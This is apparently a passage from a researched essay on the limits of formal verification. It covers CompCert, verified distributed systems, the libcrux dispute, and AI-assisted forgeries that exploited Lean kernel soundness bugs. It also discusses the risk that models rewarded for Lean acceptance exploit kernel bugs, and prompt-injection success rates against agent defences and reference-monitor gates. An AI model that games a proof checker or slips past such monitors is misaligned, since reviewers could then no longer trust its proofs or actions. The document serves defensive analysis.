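The expression in brackets is either 0 or 1, and −1 is below both, so the function should always return 1. When compiled with CompCert, it returned 0. This bug and five like it were in the unverified front end, which translates the programmer's code into the form the proof covers. Two other bugs came from CompCert's formal model of the PowerPC processor, which did not limit the size of a number inside an instruction. CompCert generated an instruction to reserve 44,432 bytes using a field that goes up to 32,768. The assembler, the next tool in the chain, rejected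 the instruction, so the error did not produce a wrong program.

The main CompCert developer then extended the verified part to cover the rules that the front end had got wrong. Yang and colleagues spent about six CPU-years testing a version from early 2011 and found no wrong-code errors.

Csmith's failure to find such errors in six CPU-years is informative because it had found them in all ten other compilers. Those compilers serve as a *positive control*, a system known to have the flaw that shows how well a test finds it. Many of the errors were in the optimisers, the part of CompCert that the proof covers best. In GCC, a widely used compiler, 49 of the 79 reported bugs were in the optimiser. Csmith's programs contain no floating-point numbers, strings or recursion, so the null result is almost no evidence of how CompCert handles them. For those features, the case for CompCert rests mainly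 on the proof.

CompCert's trusted base remained large. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) examines it part by part. The paper describes a later bug in which a program declared two arrays with the same name, one of three bytes and one of four, and CompCert took the size of the wrong one. It also discusses *soundness bugs*, which let a proof checker accept a proof of a false statement. Coq, which checks CompCert's proofs, has had about one critical bug a year, though Monniaux and Boulmé think it highly unlikely that CompCert's developers exploited one by accident.

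They also quote Gernot Heiser, seL4's lead designer, on why his team doesn't simply compile seL4 with CompCert. The two projects use different logics, and nobody can be certain that they make the same assumptions about what C programs mean. So even if both proofs are correct, they may not combine into a proof about the compiled kernel.

Some users deliberately stay within what a proof covers. CompCert has optional extensions that its proof doesn't cover. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes a nuclear plant control system whose developers strictly avoid these extensions.

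### Three verified distributed systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. Each prototype stores copies of the same data on several servers and uses a protocol to keep the copies in agreement even when machines crash or messages go missing. The researchers read the code and documentation, wrote test cases and built a tool that reordered and duplicated network packets and made disk operations fail. They spent more than eight months searching for protocol bugs in particular.

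"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" reports 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols. Eleven were in the shim layer, the code that connects the verified part to the network and disk. Verdi's server, for example, used spaces and line breaks to separate commands but did not escape them in client data. As in SQL injection, a client could request an item whose name contained a line break and a second command, and the server would run both commands.

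Three bugs were in the verification tools. IronFleet's build program, NuBuild, read the verifier's output to see whether a proof had succeeded. When the underlying prover crashed, the verifier still printed a line reporting no errors, then a second line reporting the crash. NuBuild stopped reading after the first line, so it would approve any program when the prover crashed, even one that asserted that false was true. IronFleet shipped with incompatible libraries that caused such crashes.

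The other two bugs were in specifications. IronFleet's servers recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once, but the specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch the feature off, and the modified program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and that their definition of correctness did not include this property. That's reasonable, but someone building a payment system on IronFleet would need to know that the proof doesn't rule out charging a customer twice for a repeated request.

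In one bug, a Verdi server crashed while listing the entries missing from another server that had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The function that crashed came directly from verified code. The proof about its output was correct but did not cover how much stack memory (working space for function calls) it would need. Fonseca and colleagues counted this as a shim-layer bug, but it could equally count as a failure of verified code involving a property nobody had verified.

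For comparison, the study also examined a year of bug reports from four unverified systems in real use and found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. Those systems are much larger and have many more users to report problems, so the bug counts aren't directly comparable.

Fonseca and colleagues attribute the difference to redundancy. In ordinary code, one mistake is enough to cause a failure, but a verified component can violate a proved property only if the code has a mistake and the specification or tools have a matching one that keeps verification from catching it.

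### Fuzzing verified code

Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of altered or random inputs to see whether it fails. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), Gopinathan fuzzed lean-zip, a file compression library. Ten AI agents had written and verified the library in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original.

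Gopinathan removed the theorems and documentation before giving the remaining code to an AI agent, Claude. This hid the fact that the code had been verified, which might have led the agent to give up early. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, with 105,823,818 executions in total, and wrote 48 attack files modelled on old flaws in similar software.

The agent found no memory faults in the verified code, but it found one in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24. If a file gives n as 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number the field can hold, the sum wraps round to 23, so the runtime reserves 23 bytes and then tries to read an enormous amount of data into them. A 156-byte file is enough for the attack, and the mistake is essentially the same as the one in the pgx database driver.

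The other fault was in lean-zip's own archive parser, which had no theorems. The parser did not check the size stated in a file, so a tiny file with a stated size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

The compression theorem could not have prevented either attack, because it covers only files that lean-zip's own compressor produced, and an attacker can send any file.

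*Keel* (2026) reports a better-controlled test. Keel is a verified checker. Before an operating system's kernel runs a small program, Keel checks a proof about that program, called a certificate. Its developers fuzzed Keel and an unverified checker that does the same job with the same 64 million altered certificates. Keel never crashed, hung or misused memory. The fuzzing exposed five bugs in the other checker, two of which nothing else had found. Because the same inputs exposed those bugs, Keel's null result is hard to attribute to weak fuzzing. The developers explain that fuzzing can't add to a proof but "tests what the proof trusts", which here includes the compiler and real memory.

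### The libcrux dispute

Cryspen, a company that sells verified software, makes a cryptographic library called libcrux. According to Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026), it advertised the library as offering "the highest level of assurance". Nadim Kobeissi of Symbolic Software examined libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs, and reported thirteen vulnerabilities, eleven of them new. (The paper calls the company "CE Labs".)

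Nine were in unverified code. One had caused real decryption failures in Signal, the messaging app. In another, a 32-bit message counter in hpke-rs silently returned to zero after reaching its largest value. The library then reused numbers that must never repeat, which with some ciphers lets an attacker recover messages.

Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen's libcrux* (2026) describes a security check that could never reject a signature. In the signature scheme ML-DSA, the verifier must reject a signature if any number in a certain part of it is too large. The limit is 130,994 for the smallest version of the scheme. A doubled constant in libcrux raised the limit to 262,066, but the signature format can't hold a number above 131,072, so no number could reach it. Cryspen fixed the bug in March 2026 and credited its discoverer.

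Cryspen replied a week after the first findings. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026), the company's chief research scientist, wrote that the guarantees cover only the verified modules, that the documentation identifies those modules, and that everything else needs ordinary testing and review. He accepted that unverified parts of libcrux had bugs, including one of his own in a fallback routine that his machines never ran, but wrote that "so far, no bugs have been found in the verified code". GitLab's advisory database records that the fallback routine led to wrong shared secrets and invalid signatures.

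He also described nine years of experience with HACL*, an older verified library. Its verified source generates 135,000 lines of code, and the compiler adds about 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code. His team twice found bugs in the specifications, but users more often found bugs in the unverified connecting code.

Kobeissi answered in Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* with three faults in specifications and proofs for ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on secret keys. In one specification, a decompression step should turn 0 into 0. It uses a rounding constant, 1,664, copied from the function above, so at the strongest compression it turns 0 into 832. A second specification leaves out a mathematical transformation. The third fault is a lemma stating that some 12-bit numbers, which can be as large as 4,095, always fit in a single bit.

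A proof checker should have rejected that lemma, but the build system skipped slow proofs by default and accepted their statements as true. Kobeissi found no script in the repository that turned on full checking. Cryspen's documentation nevertheless listed the module as fully verified, and Bhargavan had written that the company re-verifies all the code before accepting any change, which is hard to reconcile with what Kobeissi found. Kobeissi later found a fourth fault in the material for the ML-DSA proofs, where someone had defined the multiplication of x and y as x times x.

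These four faults were in the mathematics describing the code, and none of them made the running software give a wrong answer. bshastry (2026), in *cross checking post quantum kem part 2*, compared five ML-KEM libraries, including libcrux, over about 181 million calls and found no disagreements. That is good evidence about the code, but the comparison could not have exposed the faulty specifications, because nobody runs them.

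Bhargavan's sentence may be true if "the verified code" means the code that customers run, but Kobeissi has the better case on whether they should have called it verified. A proof that nobody runs provides no evidence, and a proof against the wrong formula would not show that the code follows the standard. The verification boundary in the documentation also differed from the one in the build system. Symbolic Software has since released a competitor to hpke-rs, so it has an interest in the argument, but anyone can check the faults in the public code.

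Kobeissi also compared libcrux with Amazon's verified cryptographic library and found the same types of failure in both. Amazon managed them better by documenting the limits systematically, running the proofs automatically and stating clearly what they covered. Slides by Amazon Web Services (2026) on two related libraries give an example of clearly stated coverage. They list 191 proofs for the C code of ML-KEM and 193 for that of ML-DSA, all of which cover memory safety and type safety. The 36 and 27 proofs for the assembly code also cover whether the code computes the right result.

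### Where the faults were

| Search | Verified code breaking a proved property | Unverified code | Specifications, models and proofs | Tools and runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, CompCert | 0 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Fonseca and colleagues, three distributed systems | 0 | 11 | 2 | 3 |
| Gopinathan, lean-zip | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| *Keel* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kobeissi, libcrux and hpke-rs | 0 | 9 | 4 | 0 |

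The table leaves out a few CompCert crashes that Yang and colleagues did not trace to a part of the compiler. The 11 in the second row include the Verdi crash caused by a lack of stack memory.

The column of zeros is meaningful because some of the searches did cover the verified code. Fonseca and colleagues searched it specifically, and Csmith and the lean-zip fuzzers tested whole programs, regardless of which parts had proofs. Kobeissi's row is weaker evidence because Kobeissi was looking for failures at the boundary. Five searches are also a small sample, mostly of well-known projects with expert authors.

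A proof is strong evidence inside the verification boundary, and testers should attack its assumptions. A team testing a medical device built on seL4 should first check that the device uses a verified version of the kernel, since a multicore version may not be verified. It should then test the peripherals that can write to memory, the boot code and whether secrets could leak through timing, before spending time looking for buffer overflows in the kernel's C code.

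The list should also include the theorem's conditions. *Pre-QED* (2026) describes a method that proves a library safe using an existing fuzzing program as the specification. The result holds for every input under 64 MB, but only for the library calls that the fuzzing program makes, so an application that calls the library differently gets no guarantee.

Testers can also look for gaps in the specification by breaking the code on purpose. If someone disables a safety feature and the program still passes verification, the specification never required that feature. Fonseca and colleagues automated this for IronFleet with a tool that disabled pieces of code at random. Depending on the function, the tool took between 18 and about 8,000 attempts on average to disable the protection against repeated requests while still passing verification. An even easier test is to give the verification tools a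 false statement and see whether they reject it, which would have caught the NuBuild fault.

One weakness of the rule is that people can only attack the assumptions they have noticed. Nobody listed stack memory as an assumption for Verdi, and a proof about a protocol can rest on a wrong model of what attackers do. This is a reason to bring in people who didn't write the proof. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents wrote verified checkers along with their specifications, and independent reviewers found faults in the specifications and trusted code that the agents' own tests had missed.

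The faults in the table were apparently all accidents. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) examines what a dishonest programmer could do with hax, the tool that translates libcrux's Rust code into a form suitable for proofs. It presents five pieces of cryptographic code with security gaps, each of which compiles, passes its functional tests and goes through hax without a warning.

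## Proof checkers attacked by AI systems in 2026

For someone who wants to pass off a false proof, the proof checker is a better target than a translation tool like hax, because a soundness bug in the checker undermines every project that relies on it. In 2026, AI systems became good at finding these bugs in Lean, whose developers had already published an argument for why an attack should fail. People stated, attacked and revised that argument in about seven months.

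### What a kernel does

A proof in Lean is an expression that a computer can check piece by piece. This one proves that if A and B are both true, then B and A are both true:

```
theorem swap (A B : Prop) : A ∧ B → B ∧ A := fun ⟨a, b⟩ => ⟨b, a⟩
```

The part after `:=` is a function that takes a pair containing a proof of A and a proof of B, and returns the pair in the opposite order. Checking the proof means confirming that each item in the new pair proves what it should.

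People rarely write long proofs this way. They give Lean hints, and a large program called the elaborator works out the full expression. Users can extend the elaborator with *metaprograms*, programs that build or alter proofs. None of this code has to be correct, because the finished expression goes to the *kernel*, a much smaller program that checks it from scratch. The kernel should reject a faulty proof even if an attacker wrote the metaprogram that built it, so the argument passes the worst-case substitution test as long as the kernel works.

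If the kernel accepts one false statement, it will accept every other one. Given a proof that 0 = 1, for example, anyone can multiply both sides by a − b and conclude that any two numbers a and b are equal.

There is good reason to trust the logic that the kernel implements. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) cites 1997 work by Werner that shows how to translate ordinary set theory into a logic of this kind, and a version of that logic back into set theory with some extra assumptions about very large infinities. The main worry is therefore a programming mistake in the kernel.

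That worry grew in 2026 because people stopped reading the proofs. Hales's project to prove the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took some 20 work-years and produced about 500,000 lines. In September, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days. Anthropic says it contains 29,511 theorems and 13 million lines. Nobody is going to read that, so confidence in the proof depends on the checkers.

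### The argument for several kernels

Lean's official kernel is written in C++, but a kernel is small enough that other people can write their own. Chris Bailey wrote nanoda in Rust, and Mario Carneiro wrote lean4lean in Lean itself. Anyone who doubts a proof can export it to a file and check it with all three kernels.

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, argued for checking proofs with multiple independent kernels in *Who Watches the Provers*, a March 2026 post, because an exploit would have to work against all of them at once. In a June presentation, Lean (2026) said, "Disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone."

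This correctly describes what an attacker needs to do. It is reassuring only if the task is hard, which depends on how the kernels' faults are related. If two programmers make unrelated mistakes, an ordinary proof is very unlikely to trigger both. De Moura's argument depended on the same being true of a proof designed to trigger both.

Stérin had run an early test in March, the month of de Moura's post, asking Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to break several kernels. The model produced seven proofs of falsehood in Rocq (the new name for Coq), two in nanoda, one in lean4lean and none in official Lean. Stérin cautioned that the expert hints were better for Rocq, so the counts don't show that Rocq is the weakest. The successes against other kernels served as a rough positive control, giving some weight to the null result for official Lean. That result also meant that no proof got past all the Lean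 kernels at once, so de Moura's argument survived its first test.

### The Collatz forgery

The result for official Lean held for about four months. On 22 July, the project released version 4.32.1 to fix a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. According to the notes from Lean (2026), exploiting the bug required a malicious metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel, where cruder exploits were already possible. The bug did not affect people who used comparator, the tool the project recommends for proofs whose authors might be dishonest. Lean's *Comparator* runs the untrusted code in a sandbox and exports the proof so the kernel can check it separately. An additional check with nanoda was optional.

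Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. The conjecture is that every whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Nobody has found an exception. Kumar's disproof left no steps out, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it.

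In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), de Moura explains that the forged proof relied on two unrelated bugs. The official kernel discarded part of the definition of a certain kind of data type without checking it. nanoda checked that part, but failed to verify a name in one kind of expression. The forger put an expression of that kind in the part that the official kernel did not check.

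If one customs officer never opens side pockets and another opens every pocket but doesn't read the labels on bottles, each would catch most smugglers that the other misses. But a smuggler who knows both habits can get past both officers by putting a mislabelled bottle in a side pocket.

The two faults were independent, but that didn't help. Independence makes an accidental double failure very rare, but a forger searching for inputs that trigger both faults needs to find only one such input. The nanoda bug had become public shortly before. Kumar thought this was a coincidence, though he could not rule out that the model had seen the report.

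lean4lean was no help either, for a simpler reason. Carneiro had ported its handling of these data types from the official kernel, so it had the same bug. Carneiro is also proving lean4lean correct, and *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports that this work had already exposed one soundness bug. But the proof did not yet cover this kind of data type. De Moura thinks that finishing it would have revealed the problem.

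### How much damage it did

On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan, who had earlier fuzzed lean-zip, traced the forgery to the kernel and reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction. De Moura's team proposed a fix within an hour of his report. nanoda's developers had fixed their own bug a week earlier, so anyone running the latest nanoda would have caught the forgery even before the official kernel was fixed. Lean advised users to update both the kernel and nanoda.

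The episode is also no reason to doubt theorems that people have honestly proved in Lean. Only a metaprogram that sent a definition straight to the official kernel could trigger the kernel's bug. If someone had typed the same definition in the ordinary way, the elaborator would have given an error, and an honest mathematician would have had no reason to bypass the elaborator.

The security advisory *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) showed Lean accepting a proof of 0 = 1 on its strictest setting while reporting that the proof assumed no axioms. The bug was more serious for software that other people depend on. Some security certifications require formal proofs at their highest level, and Brossard pointed out that anyone who had used Lean for one would have to recheck the proofs with a repaired kernel. He also noted that the project had no private channel for reporting vulnerabilities,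 which is odd for a program that people use as a security barrier.

Some people suggested restricting metaprograms. De Moura rejected this because soundness can't depend on an untrusted component to avoid building bad proofs. An attacker could skip the elaborator and write the compiled proof file directly. He is right, and the suggestion would have replaced a structural argument with an assumption about how attackers behave.

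*Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) makes a harsher criticism. Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, argues that Lean's kernel does too much. It has built-in rules for defining data types. Set theory and simpler logics can derive such definitions from a few basic axioms outside the kernel, where a mistake can't produce a contradiction. The derivations are tedious, but developers only have to do them once. Paulson also thinks that storing complete proofs for other checkers to examine wastes memory. He compares it to towing a spare car everywhere and finding, when the first one breaks down, that the spare doesn't work either. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that got past a proof assistant's kernel.

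Several of the bugs found over the next few weeks involved the same built-in rules, which supported the first criticism. Later evidence went against the second: Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in the official kernel, and nanoda caught every one he found, according to de Moura's account of 1 August.

### August and September

Version 4.33.0, released on 10 August, contained a dozen kernel changes. Under Lean's classification, five fixed soundness bugs and a sixth fixed a possible one. Two of those five bugs, including the Collatz bug, could make comparator accept an invalid proof unless the user also ran an external checker such as nanoda. Most of the remaining changes added checks as a precaution.

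The next release, on 21 August, was worse for the argument. Lean's developers describe a bug in how the kernel decided whether an expression was a statement to prove or a piece of data. OpenAI's internal models generated a forged proof that exploited the bug, and nanoda accepted the proof too. Lean's developers believed that lean4lean did not have the bug, which suggests that nanoda did and that two teams had made the same mistake. In July, the copied kernel, lean4lean, had shared the official kernel's fault, while the independent one, nanoda, had not. In August it was the other way round, so how a kernel was written is only a rough guide to which faults it has.

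In another case from the same release, the kernel stored pairs of expressions it had found equal and chained them together, so the result of one comparison could depend on earlier comparisons. An OpenAI agent built two exploits from this, and nanoda caught both.

Two further problems were below the kernel. One was that a 32-bit counter in Lean's memory management could overflow on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, and an attacker could build on this to prove a contradiction. The other was in GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic on large numbers. The portable Linux version of Lean included an old release of GMP with known bugs that could produce wrong results in rare cases. A mathematician reading the kernel's source code would have found neither problem, but both components were part of the trusted base.

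In September, the security company Trail of Bits found a way to get Lean to accept a one-page "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes the bug, which was found with GPT-5.6 in a function that cuts up text, outside Lean's kernel. The attack relies on an optional Lean command, `native_decide`, that settles a question by compiling a program, running it and accepting the answer. This is much faster than a step-by-step proof, but it adds the compiler and all the compiled code to the trusted base. Lean records the extra trust as an additional axiom, so anyone who lists the axioms behind the proof can see it. The axiom list for Anthropic's long proof of the same theorem contains only three standard axioms, so this attack casts no doubt on that proof.

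Each of these problems has a fix, but a run of fixes over two months also shows how many faults a well-regarded program had contained because nobody had looked hard enough to find them. De Moura expected more, and Brossard quotes him as saying of the Collatz bug, "This is going to keep happening."

### The revised argument

In October, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) announced a command that checks a proof inside a sandbox with the official kernel and four others. Two of the four are new. Claude wrote the first, con-leche, in Lean under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, and also wrote a proof that it is consistent. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has an interpretation in set theory, so con-leche can't accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one. This should rule out the kind of programming mistake in the kernel that caused most of the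 summer's trouble. Con-leche is no slower as a result, and checks the whole of Lean's main mathematical library in about 100 seconds.

The compiler and the runtime could still be faulty, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and a verification tool to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. De Moura considers it very unlikely that Lean's runtime and Rust's have the same bug, so running both kernels should give strong protection.

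This is the March argument applied one layer lower, and the Collatz forgery shows that the wording is wrong, because an attacker can use a different bug in each place if one proof can trigger both. The revised version is still considerably stronger. An attacker now has to corrupt a running program using only the contents of a proof file, and do so in two languages at once, without any help from mistakes in the checking algorithm.

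The new design is somewhat circular, because the official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is consistent. An AI wrote that proof, and AI-written proofs are the ones people now worry about. Rechecking the proof with nanoda would help, as would having people examine the theorem's statement, which is far shorter than the proof.

The project also runs the Lean Kernel Arena, a public set of valid and invalid proofs for testing kernels. The arena ranks kernels first by how many invalid proofs they accept, and it now includes the Collatz exploit. Testing against this set helps protect kernels from old attacks, as a list of known attack strings does for a website's filter.

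### Who wrote the proof

Two formal methods specialists have a $256 bet on whether an AI will soon fool both proof-checking software and human experts. One expects that, within a year, someone will publish a flawed AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator, and that the flaw will take at least 48 hours to find even with at least two experienced Lean programmers examining the proof. The other, who writes Lean metaprograms for a living, is betting against this. Both expect AI systems to find more soundness bugs.

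The main reason for pessimism is how companies train models. Lean can check millions of proofs automatically, which makes it an attractive source of rewards, but models trained on automatic rewards often learn to cheat. A model rewarded whenever Lean accepts a proof gains as much from exploiting a kernel bug as from finding a real proof, and on a hard enough problem the bug may be easier to find.

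The optimist replies that exploits are brittle and leave traces, which seems a good answer for kernel exploits. If someone prints the faulty definition from the Collatz file as ordinary Lean code and feeds it back in, the elaborator reports an error. A script can do this for every definition in a proof, however long the proof is. But the bet also covers theorems whose statements are subtly wrong, and a wrong definition can be valid Lean that passes every such test. Specifications of verified software have contained such mistakes for years, so the pessimist's side looks better than the history of kernel bugs alone would suggest.

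AI companies are already publishing proofs faster than anyone can examine them. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, discusses 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October, about 45% of them with Lean code. According to the post, Lean code is an important signal, but readers should run some tests on AI-written code before relying on it. In many cases, including OpenAI's papers, nobody had yet run such tests systematically.

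How much assurance a checker gives therefore depends on who wrote the proof. An honest author is not trying to exploit faults in the kernel, so acceptance by the official kernel alone is strong evidence that the proof is right. An agent rewarded for acceptance may have been searching for those faults, so a reviewer of its proofs should want up-to-date versions of several kernels, a sandbox, a look at the list of axioms, and a theorem statement written or checked by someone else. These safeguards are hardest to arrange for the largest AI-written projects. One exceeds 50 million lines, and de Moura acknowledges that the current way of running external kernels does not scale to that size.

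## Designs that remove a class of attack

A Lean user can let an untrusted AI write any proof, because a small kernel checks each one and rejects those that are invalid. Security engineers have used the same approach since the 1970s. They let the untrusted part of a system request anything, and build the rest so that nothing an attacker sends can trigger the harmful action.

### Reference monitors

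The usual component for this is the reference monitor, which James Anderson described in a 1972 planning study for the US Air Force. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) summarises Anderson's three requirements: the monitor must check every action, be tamper-proof, and be small enough to verify.

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay invoices, and a monitor lets a payment through only if the receiving account is on a list of suppliers. The company claims that the agent can't send money to any other account. Each of Anderson's requirements is a premise in the argument for this claim.

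Checking every action means that the agent cannot send money without going through the monitor. If the agent can also open the bank's website in a browser, it can pay anyone, however good the monitor is. Protection against tampering means that the monitor in use is the one reviewers examined. Without it, an agent that can edit the supplier list can add an account and then pay it. Keeping the monitor small lets reviewers establish that it applies the list correctly. They can easily check a page of code that compares account numbers, but not a second language model that judges whether each payment looks reasonable.

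None of these requirements covers the list itself. If a fraudster uses a fake supplier form to add an account to the list, even a perfect monitor will approve payments to that account.

Two design principles from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) strengthen the company's argument. One is *least privilege*, which means giving each program only the permissions its job needs. An agent that handles March's invoices needs permission to pay only the suppliers who sent one, and only the amounts due. The argument assumes that nothing the policy permits is harmful, which is easier to check when the policy permits little. If that assumption is wrong, the loss is smaller, because the fraudster on the list gets nothing without an invoice.

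*Complete mediation* overlaps with Anderson's requirement that the monitor check every action. Saltzer and Schroeder extend it to start-up, maintenance and recovery, and they are wary of relying on the saved result of an earlier check. If the monitor approves a payment file at noon and the bank collects it at midnight, the agent has twelve hours to change an account number. The safety argument therefore also needs the premise that the action that takes effect is the one the monitor checked.

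### Security mindset

The AI risk researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made a general case for designs like these in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017). One example is a website's password file. Someone with ordinary paranoia imagines a thief copying the file and adds obstacles, such as encryption. A person with a security mindset notices that the website only needs to recognise the passwords, not know them, so it can store a hash of each one, a scrambled version that is easy to compute from the password and very hard to reverse. A thief who gets past every obstacle then finds no passwords in the file.

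Yudkowsky advises looking for a short argument that the system is secure, with as few assumptions as possible, because each assumption is another chance to be wrong. A long list of blocked attacks is a poor argument by this standard because it assumes that nobody will think of an attack outside the list, which the defender usually has no reason to believe.

Counting assumptions can mislead, though, because a single phrase may contain several. The argument for hashing assumes that people choose passwords a thief can't guess, but a thief with the password file can hash millions of guesses and look for matches. So the preference for short arguments needs support from the track record of systems built this way.

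### Memory safety in Android

In C and C++, a program can write past the end of the memory it reserved, or keep using memory it has already given back. Attackers can often use such mistakes to take control of the device. Memory-safe languages such as Java, Kotlin and Rust prevent these mistakes with checks at compile time and while the program runs.

Google's Android team began to prioritise memory-safe languages for new code around 2019. Memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities that year to 24% in 2024 (Google, 2024), and *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share fell below 20% for the first time in 2025. The number of these flaws also fell, so the smaller share doesn't just reflect an increase in other flaws. The Hacker News (2025) gives 223 memory-safety flaws for 2019, and Google projected 36 for 2024 after finding 27 by September.

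The surprising part is that Google left most of the old code alone. In 2024, most of Android was still in memory-unsafe languages. Google's explanation is that vulnerabilities are mostly in new code, because people gradually find and fix the ones in old code. If a flaw survives for λ years on average, the fraction still present after t years is

```
e^(−t/λ)
```

For Android, the average lifetime of a flaw, λ, is about 2.5 years. Five-year-old code should therefore retain e⁻², or about 14%, of its original flaws, so new code should have 7.4 times as many flaws per line. Lifetimes from a wider study of open-source software give a factor of 3.4. Once programmers stop adding new flaws, the total falls as the existing code ages.

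The decline can't all be due to the change of language, because Google was also working to make its C and C++ code safer. Comparing the languages is more informative and close to the kind of test Herley asked for. Vander Stoep counts one memory-safety vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Android's Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical figure of about 1,000 per million for C and C++.

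One flaw is a tiny sample, and people have had longer to search the C and C++ code. But the gap would still be large if the Rust code actually contained a hundred such flaws. The density of flaws would then be 20 per million lines, a fiftieth of the rate for C and C++.

The single flaw was in "unsafe" code, where the structural argument is weakest. Programmers can mark a block of Rust as unsafe to do things the compiler can't check, such as accessing hardware directly. About 4% of Android's Rust, or some 200,000 lines, is in these blocks. At the rate for C and C++, that much code would contain about 200 flaws. Vander Stoep suggests that unsafe blocks have fewer because reviewers examine them more closely and because most of Rust's checks still apply.

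Google caught the flaw before release. Android's memory allocator surrounds large blocks of memory with inaccessible memory, so the overflow caused a crash that an attacker couldn't exploit. The crash also helped engineers find the bug. This is a reason to keep other defences even when a structural argument is good.

Google had spent years on those other defences, including fuzzing, but people kept finding vulnerabilities in code it had fuzzed extensively. Changing the language worked better, but only against one class of flaw, and more than 80% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025 were of other kinds.

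### A helicopter under attack

The Android figures come from ordinary development and bug reports. By contrast, HACMS, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested a redesigned system against skilled attackers. It used a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. Fisher reports in *DARPA’s HACMS Program* that professional penetration testers attacked both aircraft at the start and again after each of three 18-month phases. The testers had the source code and documentation and took part in design meetings. In the first round, they easily took remote control of both.

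The helicopter has a mission computer, which communicates with the ground and runs the camera, and a flight computer, which flies the aircraft. The mission computer originally ran one large program on Linux. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes how engineers moved this software onto the seL4 microkernel and split it into isolated compartments. They left the camera software in a Linux compartment they expected attackers could take over.

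Klein and colleagues give the security argument for the quadcopter, which has the same basic layout. Only one component can pass messages to the flight computer's driver, and it forwards only cryptographically authenticated commands. seL4 keeps the other compartments from reaching the driver or the cryptographic keys. Hostile camera software therefore can't send flight commands, even if it controls everything in its own compartment.

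According to DARPA's *HACMS*, the testers spent six weeks attacking the redesigned helicopter and failed. The engineers then gave them full administrator rights in the camera compartment, but the testers still couldn't get out of it. In February 2017 the testers attacked the helicopter again while it was flying with people on board. Klein and colleagues write that the attacks, which included a virus from a USB stick, compromised some subsystems but did not affect the aircraft's safe operation.

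This null result is unusually informative because the testers had broken into the original helicopter, which served as a positive control. Being given the camera compartment also let them concentrate on the isolation that the argument depended on, instead of spending weeks on Linux, which everyone assumed was breakable. This was worst-case substitution on real hardware. Klein and colleagues had proofs but still wanted the test because it could uncover assumptions and interface problems they had missed.

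DARPA goes too far when it says the attackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in the compartment. The proofs covered the kernel and much of its configuration, but Klein and colleagues acknowledge that the link between those proofs and the security of the whole system was informal. The designers also chose to limit the test. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues explain in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the project treated every command from an authorised user as legitimate, so it offers no protection against someone with stolen credentials. They could not promise that commands would arrive if an attacker jammed the radio. The helicopter's flight computer still ran an unverified operating system, which they accepted because the mission computer stood between it and the outside world.

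The engineers also rewrote much of the critical software in a safer language, so the result doesn't show how much seL4 contributed by itself. But it is good evidence that separating a system into compartments can contain a capable attacker who already has a foothold.

### Gates for AI agents

An AI agent faces a similar problem whenever it reads an email or a web page, because the text may contain a prompt injection. Some defences try to make the model resist by training it to ignore instructions in documents, marking untrusted text, or having another model look for attacks. Adaptive attackers have broken twelve published defences, most of them at success rates above 90%. For Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, Narisetty and colleagues cite attack success rates that rise from 4.7% with one attempt to 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

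Other defences leave the model unchanged and put a gate (a reference monitor written in ordinary code) between the model and its tools. Many gates are based on Biba's integrity model from the 1970s, under which a program that has read untrusted data may no longer authorise an action that requires trust.

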